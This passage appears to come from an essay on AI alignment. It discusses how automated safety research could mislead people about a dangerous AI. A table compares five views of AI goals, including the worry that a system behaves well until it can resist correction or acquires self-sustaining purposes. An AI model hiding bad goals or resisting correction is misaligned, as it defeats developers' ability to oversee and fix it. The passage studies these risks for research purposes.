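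*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage their work. This is less of a danger for flattery, where a test can expose a bad method, than for a question such as whether a system would accept correction once it could refuse. Nobody can safely test for that on a system that is able to refuse.

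### Which results would count against each view

A developer can combine most of these methods, and several suit more than one view. The views differ more in which danger they make urgent and which results they cannot easily explain.

| View | Main worry | Method it favours | Result that would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI will become a coherent pursuer of goals | A system with the wrong goals behaves well until it can resist correction | Give it the right values, or a lasting willingness to accept correction, before it can resist | Far more capable agents, without special training, pass up useful resources and let developers change their goals |
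| Language models produce text without meaning or aims | People trust what a model writes about itself, and companies avoid blame for what it does | Measure and correct behaviour, and hold the makers responsible | Researchers change one internal state, and the model's plans, tools and stopping point all change to suit a new goal on unfamiliar tasks |
| Language models already have beliefs and desires | Developers mistake one desire for another that has so far led to the same behaviour | Experiments that separate the possible goals, and tools that read and change internal states | No goal predicts what models do once the wording changes, and changing the supposed goal states has no effect |
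| The goals belong to a character | Training strengthens the wrong character, or the model drifts away from the right one | Constitutions, good role models, inoculation prompting and limits on drift | Stories and role models stop affecting the most capable models, which pursue aims that no character would have |
| AI systems have purposes, but not their own | Developers build systems that sustain themselves and acquire purposes of their own | Keep AI systems as tools, with limited tasks and authority | A system whose behaviour does nothing to sustain it holds on to a goal that nobody gave it, through many unrelated jobs |
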